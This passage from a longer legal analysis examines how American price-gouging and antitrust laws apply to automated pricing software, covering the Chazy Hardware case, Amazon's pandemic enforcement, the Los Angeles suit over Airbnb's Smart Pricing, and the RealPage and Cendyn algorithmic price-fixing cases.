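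The 2026 rules are stricter for large sellers. The state presumes a violation whenever a seller with more than 30% of the market for an essential product raises its price by any amount during a disruption. With a baseline of $22, a ride-hailing company of that size would need a defence for a fare of $22.01. An agent that moves prices up and down by a few cents all day will trigger the presumption within minutes of a blackout unless the seller caps its prices at the baseline.

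In 2023 the attorney general justified this presumption by pointing to markets where "coordination or tacit collusion is most likely". An anti-gouging rule therefore covers some high prices that competition law generally leaves alone, but only if they rise in an emergency. The 30% market-share threshold fits single-firm power better than coordination by software, since five petrol chains with 20% each would fall below it even if they all used the same pricing service. The 2023 draft would also have covered sellers in concentrated markets, according to Troutman Pepper. The memo on the final rules mentions only the 30% share.

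New York and California use other baselines for a seller with no earlier price. In New York, the presumption of gouging applies when a new essential product is priced more than 10% above what a comparable product sold for before the disruption. California limits a seller who had no price before the declaration to 50% above cost. If an online reseller buys torches for $10 each and starts listing them the day after a flood, the limit in California is $15. If similar torches sold for $12 before the flood, New York's presumption applies above $13.20.

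Once a person has entered the baseline price, one line of code can enforce a 10% limit by capping prices at 1.1 times the baseline. The limit has to apply to every price the agent posts, because both statutes prohibit offers as well as sales. A learning agent that occasionally tries a random price could break the law with an offer that nobody accepts. Refunds like Uber's in Sydney don't help a rider who rejects an extreme quote, but the quote itself could violate the law in New York.

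### The cost defence and Chazy Hardware

New York lets a seller rebut the initial case by showing that the increase only preserves its earlier profit margin, or that it faced additional costs outside its control. The 2026 rules cover production, labour, storage and distribution costs, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King. On a plain reading, labour includes overtime and distribution includes express delivery, which would partly answer R Street's objection that the draft rules might exclude these costs.

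California's defence is narrower. The increase must be directly attributable to what the supplier charged or, for services, to labour and materials. The final price may then exceed the sum of the seller's cost and customary markup by no more than 10%. The statute does not specify whether that markup is a fixed amount or a percentage of cost. Suppose a shop buys an item for $6 and sells it for $10, and the supplier raises its price to $9. The limit is $14.30 if the markup is a fixed $4, and $16.50 if it is two thirds of cost.

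Chazy Hardware, the New York shop that fetched 54 generators from Vermont during the 1998 ice storm, lost its case over how it allocated its costs. According to the 1998 judgment, reproduced in FindLaw's *People v. Chazy Hardware, Inc*, the shop paid $533 for each of the 34 smaller generators and $656 for each of the 20 larger ones. On Saturday it took orders at $780 and $890. On Sunday, with 14 small generators and one large one still unsold, it raised the price of both models to $1,190. The shop said it needed the increase to cover $5,065 in extra costs for the trip, for opening on a day when it normally closed, and for servicing the generators.

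The judge added the shop's usual 28% markup to the smaller model's purchase price, which gave $683, and then added a share of the extra costs. Whether the Sunday price looks reasonable depends on the size of that share.

| How the $5,065 is divided | Price of the smaller generator |
|---|---|
| Equally among all 54 generators, as the judge did | $777 |
| Only among the 15 sold on Sunday | $1,021 |
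| Only among those 15, with the 28% markup on the extra costs too | $1,114 |
| Price that the shop charged on Sunday | $1,190 |

If the costs are divided equally, the Saturday price of $780 already covered them, and the Sunday price of $1,190 had no justification. Allocating all the costs to the Sunday buyers justifies a price much closer to $1,190, but still below it. The Sunday increases totalled $6,040, which is $975 more than the extra costs the shop claimed. R Street is largely right to describe the case as a dispute over cost allocation, but on the judgment's figures, even a generous cost defence would have left part of the price unexplained. Other businesses in the county were also selling generators during the storm, which weakens R Street's claim that the alternative was no generators at all.

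The case might end differently today. In 1998 the statute accepted only costs that a supplier had imposed, and the judge noted that none of the shop's extra costs came from its supplier. The statute now accepts any additional cost outside the seller's control. The shop chose to send a truck over icy roads and to open on a Sunday, so those costs may not qualify, but it could instead try to show that it had only preserved its margin. It would still have to explain why 15 customers should pay for a trip that supplied 54.

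A pricing agent makes this allocation without anyone discussing it. If the program sets each price from the cost of the latest delivery, the people who buy after an expensive delivery pay its full cost. If it averages the cost of everything in stock, early and late buyers share the expense. If it uses the replacement cost, it also raises the price of existing stock. Neither state's text fits that last practice well, because both refer to additional costs that the seller bore, and the seller bought that stock at the old price.

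Matching a competitor or a market index is not a cost either. Under New York's 2023 draft, relying on "an external index for pricing" would not show that an increase was based on cost. Proskauer notes that California's exception does not expressly exclude increases tied to an index, though a seller there still has to show what its supplier charged. CSP Daily News reports a New York case in which a petrol station claimed that it had raised prices only because its supplier did. The judge found that the station's usual markup of 87 cents a gallon had risen as high as $1.43 after a hurricane. A repricing rule that copied a nearby station's prices could widen the margin in the same way while the seller believed that costs explained the price.

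The margin defence could help a ride-hailing company more than the cost defence. A company that keeps 20% of each fare would keep $4.40 of a $22 fare and $9 of a $45 fare. Bond, Schoeneck & King describe the test for large sellers as whether the profit per sale stayed the same. The company would fail if it kept $9 of the $45 fare, but it could pass if it kept $4.40 and paid the driver the other $40.60. Uber did something similar after Hurricane Sandy, when it gave its share of the doubled fares to drivers. The text leaves open whether the driver is also a seller, in which case the driver's margin would have risen instead.

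The 2023 draft had a version of this defence for algorithmic prices, which let a seller show that its average profit per unit was the same as a week before the disruption. Under that test, a company could double its profit on half of its rides if it made nothing on the others. The average is easy to compute from a pricing program's records, but it would not help the riders who paid the high fares. The memo on the final rules does not mention this provision.

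### The seller, and what the seller knew

New York's prohibition covers every party in the chain of distribution, from manufacturer to shop. California's covers any "person, contractor, business, or other entity" that sells or offers the goods. A company that lets a program set its prices is still the seller under both laws, whoever wrote the program.

Anti-gouging laws are harder to apply to the firm that supplies the pricing program. A company such as Kalibrate sells software to petrol stations but does not sell petrol, so it is not obviously part of the fuel supply chain. If its settings produced an illegal price at 500 stations, the natural defendants would be the stations' owners. Marketplaces raise a different difficulty because they host offers while other businesses set the prices, as in the case against Airbnb after the Los Angeles fires.

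The statute also has limited force outside New York. It covers sales between businesses only if the product is in New York before the sale. According to R Street, section 600.9 of the 2025 draft was meant to cover online sellers in other states. Lauren Roth, a law professor quoted by Newsday, doubted that the attorney general had authority over suppliers who do no business in New York, and the federal constitution limits how far a state's law can reach.

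Neither text requires the seller to have known about the emergency or to have intended to exploit it. The judge in the Chazy case called the shop's efforts "commendable", said it had miscalculated its costs, and still found a violation. A company could not escape liability by explaining that no employee chose the price. A criminal prosecution in California would be harder, because it would probably depend on what a person in the company did or neglected to do.

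One part of New York's law does concern the seller's conduct. Under the 2026 rules, unfair leverage includes high-pressure sales tactics, such as physical confinement or threats of violence, which a pricing program cannot use. It also includes exploiting buyers' lack of alternatives. A demand-estimating agent does this whenever it raises a price because it forecasts that customers will keep buying. It would make the same calculation on a busy Saturday, but in a blackout the calculation exploits the customers' need, and the forecast would be evidence of how much.

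The leading decision on this point, from 1988, also involved generators. LexPlug's summary, *People v. Two Wheel Corp*, describes a Long Island retailer that sold them during the power failure after Hurricane Gloria in 1985. New York's highest court held that a price can be unconscionable when the merchant exploits the unequal bargaining power that a disruption creates. It added that gross disparities in some sales can raise a presumption against every increase on the same goods during the same event. A pricing agent that charges a few extreme prices in the first hour could therefore raise a presumption against thousands of smaller increases later.

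Sellers have argued that such standards are too vague to follow. The Chazy court rejected the argument, as did a New York appeals court in a pandemic case against a disinfectant distributor, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The Attorney General's Petition Alleging Respondent Disinfectant-Distributor Engaged in Price Gouging*.

A software company might try to use an argument from the judgment in the Chazy case. The shop said it had no pre-storm price for generators, since its only one had stood unsold for 15 months. The judge answered that the shop had established its pricing method, cost plus 28%, before the storm, and he used that as the baseline. A ride-hailing company could claim that its method was also unchanged, because the same formula set fares before and during the storm. The comparison is poor because a fixed markup raises the price only when costs rise, while a surge formula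 raises it whenever customers are desperate. If courts accepted an unchanged surge formula as a baseline, the law would have no effect on any seller that had automated its pricing in advance.

### Lawsuits, penalties and records

In New York, section 396-r gives the attorney general the power to sue and to ask a court, on five days' notice, to stop the sales. California lets the attorney general, local prosecutors and private individuals bring cases. A customer who overpaid can therefore sue directly under California's statute, while in New York the customer complains to the attorney general and hopes for restitution.

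Penalties grow with the number of sales, and software can make thousands of sales before anyone notices a mistake. A New York court may impose up to $25,000 per violation or three times the gross receipts from the goods, whichever is greater. California's civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and a criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in jail or both. If a program sold 10,000 rides at an illegal $45 in one evening and each ride counted as a violation, the maximum in New York would be $250 million, since three times the receipts would be only $1.35 million. California's maximum civil penalty would be $25 million, if its statute covers rides.

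Judges can set penalties below those maximums. Chazy Hardware paid a penalty of $1,500, about $100 for each generator sold at the higher price, and refunded the difference between its Saturday and Sunday prices. The judge took into account the company's good reputation and its effort to help.

Bond, Schoeneck & King advise businesses to record every change in price and cost as it happens and to keep the records for several years. Pricing software already logs most prices, so an automated seller should be able to reconstruct what it charged more easily than a hardware shop. Whether the log also shows the reason for an increase depends on the software. If the software adds a fixed markup to cost, each increase in the log follows a higher supplier price. A Q-learning agent's log shows the price and the profit but not a cost that would explain the change. A demand-estimating program's log may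 show that the cost stayed the same while forecast demand rose.

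## Enforcement against platforms: the pandemic and the Los Angeles fires

Helveston reviewed about twenty years of American enforcement against price gouging and found that most cases end with a cease-and-desist letter or similar warning, and that most sellers sued by a state settle. Courts have therefore ruled on few emergency prices, and hardly ever on a price set by software. The main disputes over who is responsible for a price involve online platforms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states and shoppers tried to hold marketplaces responsible for what their sellers charged, and after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 the city sued Airbnb over an automated pricing tool.

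### Whom the states pursued in 2020

By the end of March 2020, Michigan's attorney general had received more than 1,600 complaints of price gouging and Kentucky's more than 1,500. Within a month of the national emergency declaration, Virginia had sent over 150 investigative letters and New York had issued 550 violation notices.

Many of the targets had bought scarce goods to resell online. Two brothers in Tennessee travelled 1,300 miles buying up hand sanitiser and wipes, then listed them on Amazon at several times what they had paid. The first batch sold at once. Amazon removed the listings the next day, and the brothers later settled with the state by surrendering their remaining stock, which went to charity. An Ohio seller who asked almost 18 times the retail price for N95 masks refunded $15,000. An Iowa man who had 272 marked-up products online ignored the state's warnings and paid a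 $3,000 fine.

Helveston's review also includes cases against larger companies. Minnesota accused an egg producer of tripling its prices and earning an extra $2.1 million. Three fuel retailers in Idaho settled by giving drivers $1.5 million in credits, and a New Jersey company paid North Carolina $150,000 after offering health care providers seven million masks at twice the retail price. Federal prosecutors generally took the bigger hoarding cases, such as one against two importers who had more than 11 million items of protective equipment.

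The case closest to automated pricing arose from the 2021 winter storm that overwhelmed the Texas power grid. One electricity provider's contracts tied its rates to demand, so prices rose without anyone at the company deciding on each increase, and some customers' bills reached fifty times the normal rate. The state sued for price gouging. Under the settlement, the provider released customers from their storm bills, but those who had already paid had to file claims in the company's bankruptcy. No court decided whether customers' earlier acceptance of a pricing formula excuses the prices it produces in an emergency.

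### Demands on the marketplaces

On 25 March 2020, 33 attorneys general asked Amazon, Facebook, eBay, Walmart and Craigslist to watch their sellers' prices more closely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of four who led the effort, gave examples from that month, including a two-litre bottle of hand sanitiser for $250 on Craigslist and an eight-ounce bottle for $40 on Facebook Marketplace.

The attorneys general wanted the companies to compare each offer with the seller's past prices and with other sellers' prices for similar goods, stop any significant departure from pre-emergency prices, and provide a page for complaints. Their most ambitious request was for protection to begin before any official declaration, as soon as the companies' own systems detected an approaching storm or a health risk. A marketplace can detect a rush for batteries as it happens, so it is well placed to limit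 prices in the hours before the law applies.

The letters only made requests. Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey took a firmer line in *AG Healey Tells Amazon, Facebook, Walmart, and Others* (2020), telling the companies that marketplaces aren't exempt from price gouging laws.

Amazon had systems for part of this work. Early in the pandemic, it reported in *Price gouging has no place in our stores* that automated checks and a team of investigators had removed well over half a million offers, and that it had suspended more than 3,900 selling accounts in its US store. Amazon also referred sellers to prosecutors. In *It's time for Congress to establish a federal price gouging law*, it credits those referrals with helping the Tennessee investigation, a case in Alaska, and warnings to five sellers in Washington state.

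These figures are far larger than New York's 550 notices, but they come from Amazon itself. Neither statement includes the price increase that triggers removal or the number of lawful offers removed by mistake, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's standard was stricter or looser than the law. Amazon also sells its own stock alongside other sellers, so its checks on its own prices are not independent.

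Amazon asked Congress for a federal law limiting prices in emergencies, with a single trigger and a baseline such as the 90 days before the emergency. It wanted the limits to apply to "the party who actually sets the price". More than half of the products on Amazon come from outside sellers who, the company says, set their own prices, so such a law would rarely make Amazon liable for those prices. The sellers' trade association described this arrangement differently in court.

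### Can one state police a national price?

The dispute led to *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. In March 2020 Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, subpoenaed six Kentucky-based sellers after complaints that masks and other essentials were marked up by as much as 1,951% on Amazon. One of the six was a member of the Online Merchants Guild, which sued to stop him. The Guild's director told the court that sellers only propose prices and that Amazon has the final say. He added that Amazon charges one price nationwide and that sellers cannot withhold their goods from particular states.

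The Guild relied on a constitutional doctrine that bars a state from controlling trade wholly outside its borders. The court illustrated the problem with a hypothetical shop in Lexington, Kentucky, that sells widgets on Amazon for $5 and raises the price to $50 in the emergency. Kentucky's law protects increases of up to 10%, so the shop cuts its price to $5.50 to be safe. Because Amazon allows only one price nationwide, buyers in the other 49 states pay $5.50 too. The trial judge had concluded that Kentucky was in effect dictating prices across the country and blocked the investigations.

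The appeals court lifted that block in April 2021. It accepted that Kentucky's law could in practice cap the national price, but held that a state violates the doctrine only if its law directly or inevitably controls trade outside the state. Here the effect depended on Amazon's choice of a single price. If Amazon let sellers set a separate price for Kentucky, or keep their goods out of the state, the law would have almost no effect elsewhere.

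Pricing software further weakens the sellers' argument because it can easily set a different price for each state. A company whose program already sets prices by location can add a ceiling for one state, so it would struggle to show that the state controls its prices everywhere else. A seller that charges one price everywhere has to follow the strictest law that applies to it. Alabama presumes gouging only at an increase of 25%, so the widget could cost up to about $6.25 there without raising that presumption, but the shop would still have to charge no more than $5.50 to be safe in Kentucky.

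The decision covers Kentucky sellers and Kentucky buyers, and does not settle whether the state could pursue a seller in Ohio. The court also considered only whether the Guild was likely to win. It relied on the Guild's untested description of Amazon and left the other constitutional objections, including vagueness, to the trial court.

Kentucky's statute protects prices that are generally consistent with fluctuations in regional or national markets, a defence that could help an automated seller. A repricing rule that copies rivals' prices could produce such a price, even if the rivals' own programs had caused the fluctuation.

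### The shoppers' case against Amazon

Shoppers have tried to make Amazon itself pay by suing in Washington state, where it is headquartered. The state has no anti-gouging statute, so they relied on its general ban on unfair trade practices. In *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2024), the Washington Supreme Court described some of their purchases in April 2020 and compared the prices with those of 31 January, when the federal government declared a public health emergency. The earlier prices in the table are calculated from the increases stated in the opinion.

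| Purchase | Price in April 2020 | Increase since 31 January | Earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bottles of bleach | $58.19 | 168% | about $22 |
| Two pounds of dried yeast | $39.97 | 469% | about $7 |
| Flea spray | $14.19 | 58% | about $9 |

The yeast purchase came nine days after the attorneys general wrote to Amazon. The buyer says he complained to several employees and never got a refund. If he is right, Amazon's checks either missed a price more than five times the earlier one or allowed it.

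In August 2024 the court held that price gouging may be an unfair practice under Washington law, but it refused to treat every emergency increase of 15% or more as unlawful. The case then returned to a federal judge, Robert Lasnik, who in January 2026 rejected Amazon's request to dismiss it. He found it plausible that shortages, health directives and the shift to online shopping had left buyers "no meaningful choice", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

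Retail Systems' *Amazon faces class-action price gouging case after US judge rejects dismissal* reports that the claim covers both outside sellers' offers, which Amazon allegedly failed to stop, and increases on Amazon's own stock. Amazon cannot blame another seller for the prices of its own stock. The case has moved slowly, and Law360's *Steinberg et al v. Amazon.com Inc* lists disputes over records in December 2025 and February 2026, nearly six years after the purchases. The shoppers accused Amazon of deleting documents, and Amazon accused the shoppers of failing to hand theirs over.

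### Smart Pricing and the Los Angeles fires

Governor Gavin Newsom declared a state of emergency in Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, which brought California's 10% limit into force. The fires killed at least 31 people and damaged or destroyed over 16,000 buildings, according to Stempel's Reuters report, *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*. They forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and many needed somewhere to stay that night.

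Airbnb hosts can set their own prices or switch on Smart Pricing, a tool that adjusts a listing's price as demand changes without the host approving each change. Stempel reported that the city alleges in its lawsuit that prices rose by more than 10% at thousands of properties between 7 and 17 January. Airbnb then disabled Smart Pricing in Los Angeles and Ventura counties.

Suppose a flat cost $200 a night on 6 January, and the legal maximum from the next day was $220. If the tool raised the price to $280 because of the rush, a family that booked two weeks would pay $840 more than the law allowed, and the host might not know the price until the booking came in.

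In July 2025 the city estimated that there were at least 2,000 of these properties and possibly more than 3,000. It now puts the figure at 2,600 or more. *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* (Lane, 2026), an article for short-term rental investors, dates the 2,600 figure to 3 March 2025, when the tool had been off for more than six weeks. If that date is right, some hosts may have raised prices by hand, or prices the tool had already raised may have stayed up after it was turned off. Airbnb's records could show which happened, but there is no published figure for how many of these listings used Smart Pricing.

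City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto announced the lawsuit against Airbnb on 18 July 2025. The city wants an injunction against unlawful rents, restitution for guests who overpaid, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Lawsuit Against Airbnb* (Los Angeles City Attorney, 2025). It also accuses Airbnb of displaying "verified" badges for hosts with false identities and for addresses that do not exist. Dixon (2025), in *Calif. Accuses Airbnb Of Price-Gouging During Wildfires*, reports that the alleged gouging went on for weeks despite warnings from the state's attorney general.

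The potential penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 2,600 properties counted once, the maximum would be $6.5 million, or about five hours of Airbnb's 2024 revenue of $11.1 billion. If each property had ten unlawful bookings and each booking counted, the maximum would be $65 million, or about two days' revenue.

### Airbnb's defence

Airbnb disputes the allegations and argues that hosts set the prices. At a hearing on 22 June 2026, its lawyer told the judge that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an "optional" tool (Varona 2026, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*). The argument has some force, because a hardware shop that rents a repricing program is responsible for the prices it posts, and a host who switches on Smart Pricing has made a similar choice. But Airbnb also runs the marketplace, advertises the listings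 and collects the payments, which a software supplier does not usually do for a shop.

Airbnb also says that hosts get an error message if they try to raise a price more than 10% above its pre-emergency level. This check requires a baseline price for each listing, a list of the areas under a declaration and a rule that rejects higher prices. Airbnb could have used the same check to cap the prices set by its own Smart Pricing tool. Press reports do not give the date when the error messages began, and a check introduced on 17 January would not have helped a family that booked on 9 January.

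Airbnb, its chief executive and its affiliated charity contributed nearly $30 million to the disaster recovery, including free emergency housing for almost 24,000 people. These contributions may influence a judge setting a penalty, but they don't affect whether a given price was lawful.

### The June 2026 ruling

On 30 June, the Los Angeles City Attorney announced that Judge Robert Broadbelt of the Los Angeles Superior Court had refused to dismiss the case (*City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging*, 2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so he has not found that Airbnb gouged anyone.

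Lane gives the most detailed account of the judge's reasoning. The city alleges that Airbnb can switch off Smart Pricing in an emergency to comply with local laws, and the judge cited this as support for the allegation that Airbnb controls prices. He added that the pricing claim could proceed even if hosts set the prices, because the city alleges that Airbnb advertises those prices and charges guests for the stays. Stempel reports the same conclusion. The judge also allowed the claim about verified hosts and addresses to proceed.

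The second part of this reasoning lets the case continue without deciding who sets a price chosen by software. The table shows who could be liable for an unlawful price under each reading of the law.

| How the price came about | Only the price-setter is liable | Advertising and charging is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The host typed it in | Host | Airbnb, as well as the host |
| Smart Pricing chose it | Host or Airbnb, depending on who counts as the setter | Airbnb, and possibly the host |
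| Another firm's program chose it for the host | Probably the host | Airbnb, as well as the host |

Under the broader reading, the city does not have to prove which listings used Smart Pricing. That reading also covers increases that hosts made after Airbnb switched the tool off, which matters if the count of 2,600 dates from March.

The same reading makes the case a less direct test of automated pricing, because the city could win without any finding about Smart Pricing. Airbnb would be just as liable for a price that a host typed in by hand. Airbnb has good reason to contest such a broad rule again at trial or on appeal. If a higher court rejected the rule, the outcome would depend on who controlled Smart Pricing. Control could also affect the penalty, since a judge may be harsher on a company whose own software raised prices than on one that displayed its hosts' prices.

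According to Lane, the case was in discovery in December 2026, which means each side could demand the other's records. Airbnb's logs should record which listings had Smart Pricing on, when each price crossed the limit and whether a host or the tool changed it.

### Blueground and the other Los Angeles cases

The city has already settled with Blueground, which rents out furnished homes and had about 200 properties in Los Angeles. The city accused it of raising some rents by 10% to more than 50% over the prices it had advertised days before the fires. Blueground will pay $1.2 million in penalties and reimburse tenants who overpaid, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (May 2026). The judgment also bars the company from breaking the price-gouging laws again and covers unrelated claims about rent control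 and unfair lease terms.

The penalty averages $6,000 for each of Blueground's properties, including those whose rents it did not raise. The maximum for a single violation is $2,500, so the settlement must reflect several violations per property, the other claims, or both. At the same rate, the penalty for 2,600 Airbnb properties would be $15.6 million. The comparison is rough because Blueground rents out its homes under its own name and could not argue that somebody else had set the prices. The city's announcement does not mention pricing software.

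Prosecutors have also pursued more traditional targets:

- The owner of the Langham hotel in Pasadena agreed to pay $320,000 to settle a lawsuit by the county's district attorney, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Owner of Pasadena's Langham hotel to pay $320K* (2026).
- An estate agent will pay $20,000 and face probation after a displaced couple said that the rent on a house he had listed had gone up by 38%, as Wagner (2026), in *LA real estate agent will pay $20K and face probation*, reports.
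- The city sued 911 Housing Solutions, which houses people at their insurers' expense, over rents that included one 126% above the pre-emergency rate. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Continues to Enforce Price Gouging Laws* (2026) announced that suit in February.

Tenants can also go to court themselves. A tenants' organisation sued several corporate landlords, and the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Court rejects landlords' attempt to dismiss price gouging lawsuit following wildfires* (2025).

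### Speed, detection and targets

The dates show how far the courts lag behind a tool that can change prices automatically.

| Event | Date | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb disables Smart Pricing | about 17 January 2025 | 10 days |
| Tenants' organisation sues landlords | 21 February 2025 | 6 weeks |
| City announces its suit against Airbnb | 18 July 2025 | 6 months |
| City announces the Blueground settlement | 20 May 2026 | 16 months |
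| Airbnb fails to get the case dismissed | June 2026 | 17 months |

Airbnb's own step was the only one of these that could have lowered the price of a room in the first two weeks, and it came after the most urgent searches. A lawsuit can later refund people who paid an unlawful price, but a family that saw the price and slept in a car has no payment to recover. Uber's 2014 agreement with New York avoided part of this delay because it set the formula for a price cap before the next storm.

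Officials in the pandemic relied heavily on complaints, which work best when buyers know the usual price. Anyone can see that $250 is too much for hand sanitiser, but an evacuee looking at an unfamiliar flat does not know what it cost a week earlier and may not notice an increase from $200 to $240. To show that Blueground had raised its rents, the city needed to know what the company had advertised before the fires. Platforms keep such histories for every listing and can search them automatically, but Amazon's half a million removals did not prevent the purchases in the shoppers' lawsuit.

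The defendants have mostly been businesses and individuals who owned the goods or rented out the homes. Airbnb is an exception, but the judge's broader reasoning depends on its role as a marketplace that advertises homes and takes payment. A company that only sells pricing software to hosts does neither, so that reasoning would not apply to it. Feldstein Soto is sponsoring a state bill to close loopholes in section 396 that she says let property owners raise rents far beyond the 10% limit. Her announcement does not mention pricing tools or their suppliers.

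## Competition law and high prices without an agreement

The cases against RealPage show that competition law, unlike the reasoning in the Airbnb case, can apply to a company that only supplies pricing software. But the plaintiff has to prove that rival sellers coordinated, and in a shortage their prices may have risen together because they all ran low on stock.

### Why the law requires an agreement

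If the six owners in the canister town phone one another during the blackout and agree to charge €70, they commit a crime under section 1 of the Sherman Act. If each owner's program sets the price at €70 because that owner's stock is running low, nobody has broken that law, although buyers pay the same price.

The law treats high prices set without an agreement differently from those set by agreement, partly for practical reasons. Every seller watches its rivals, and a court that forbade this would have to tell the seller what to do instead. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a 1968 White House task force, which concluded that antitrust law "cannot order the several firms to ignore each other's existence". Courts also worry about discouraging independent competition. Chen cites a 2015 appeal over text-message prices, in which the judges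 wrote that tacit collusion is not a violation "and probably shouldn't be". Plaintiffs therefore need evidence that tends to rule out independent action, usually evidence that the sellers communicated in some way.

Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices". Since a 1972 judgment on dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice has used the term for sellers who knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without a formal agreement. A single meeting where rivals reveal their planned prices can be enough. But the EU told the OECD in 2017 that producers may still consider competitors' current and foreseeable conduct when they change their own prices. European law therefore covers looser contact between sellers than American law does, but it still requires some contact.

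A firm acting alone has even more freedom in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolising a market by excluding rivals, but sets no limit on what a monopolist may charge. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", reasoning that the prospect of high profits attracts investment. If a flood closed five of the six shops, the last one could sell its ten canisters at €95 each without violating the act.

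### Agreements that software carries out

Software makes little legal difference when people have already agreed to fix prices. David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2015 to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. He and his competitors had adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes, and Topkins had written code that carried out their agreement. He agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

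Trod, the British poster seller, pleaded guilty in the same American investigation and agreed to pay $50,000. In Britain, the competition authority fined Trod £163,371 but did not fine GBE, because GBE had reported the cartel. Their agreement not to undercut each other applied only to products that no third seller offered more cheaply. Such an agreement has more effect in a shortage, when cheaper sellers run out and buyers can choose only between the two partners.

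A cartel can also raise a pricing agent's prices without the shop's knowledge. On 30 June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued three egg producers, Cal-Maine, Hickman's and Versova, alleging that they coordinated to manipulate a price benchmark. Bird flu had repeatedly made eggs scarce in the preceding years. A grocer's program that adds a fixed margin to a benchmark-linked cost would raise prices in response to an inflated benchmark just as it would in a real shortage. The grocer could then truthfully cite its higher costs as a defence under an anti-gouging law.

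### One pricing service, many sellers

Shared software raises a harder question because competitors using it may never speak to one another. Lawyers call the usual theory hub and spoke. The supplier is the hub, each client's contract is a spoke, and the plaintiff must show a rim, meaning some understanding among the clients.

In *Meyer v. Kalanick*, Uber rider Spencer Meyer applied that theory to surge pricing. He argued that Uber's drivers, as independent businesses, had agreed through the app to charge the fares its software set. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let the claim proceed, based on his allegation that a driver acting alone would have had no interest in accepting those terms. The case then went to arbitration, where Uber won in 2020. An arbitrator's award sets no precedent, so it remains open whether such an arrangement breaks competition law.

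The self-interest test is much less useful in a shortage. On an ordinary day, a canister shop that raised its price alone would lose its customers, so a simultaneous increase by all the shops is suspicious. During the blackout, if five shops kept charging €20 and served the first 50 households to arrive, the sixth could still sell its ten canisters at about €93. Raising the price is profitable whatever the other shops do, so a simultaneous increase is weak evidence of an agreement.

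#### RealPage

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in 2024 and added six property managers in 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of unlawful agreement. In the first, landlords shared private data on leases, renewals and occupancy through the software. In the second, they adopted a product that both they and RealPage knew would align their rents. In a later notice on the landlord Willow Bridge, which accepted a proposed judgment in July 2026, the Justice Department applies the same theory to a single user.

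A court approved RealPage's settlement in May 2026, according to *Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a survey by the law firm Arnold & Porter. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension. The terms were written for ordinary rental markets, but several would matter after a fire or flood.

| Term | Consequence after a disaster |
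|---|---|
| When it calculates a rent, the software generally may not use competing properties' private data | It cannot see that nearby buildings have filled up, unless public listings show it |
| Private data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Rivals' experience of the shortage stays out of the models for at least a year |
| Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state | They cannot learn from pooled data how one city's rents react to a fire |
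| Landlords set their own limits on automatic changes, equal in both directions | A landlord who lets rents fall by at most 3% at a time also limits increases to 3% |
| RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who rejects a recommendation | Staff can refuse an increase |

None of this prevents the software from raising one landlord's rents because applications for that landlord's own units have surged. Without an anti-gouging law, the increase would be legal.

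The settlement did not end the litigation. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate class action that renters had brought against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Other claims continue. The states say the federal settlement leaves their case intact (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*), and a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled a March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

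#### The hotel cases

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over software from the same supplier, Cendyn, and two appeals courts reached different results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. Competitors do not form an agreement merely by independently choosing the same software, and the licences left each hotel free to set its own rates. The court refused a rehearing in December (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*).

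In July 2026, in an opinion by Judge McKee (2026), the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, the Atlantic City case against six casino-hotels, and sent it back to the trial court. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible conflict that the Supreme Court might take up.

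The conflict between the Ninth and Third Circuits may be smaller than it looks. Baker McKenzie's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Limits of Antitrust Liability for Algorithmic Pricing Tools* explains that the Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal and relied on the individual licences. In the Atlantic City case, the trial judge found no allegation that the software pooled the hotels' private data. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the Third Circuit read the same complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's data "along with" its competitors'. The Ninth Circuit had itself said that pooling confidential information could raise concerns.

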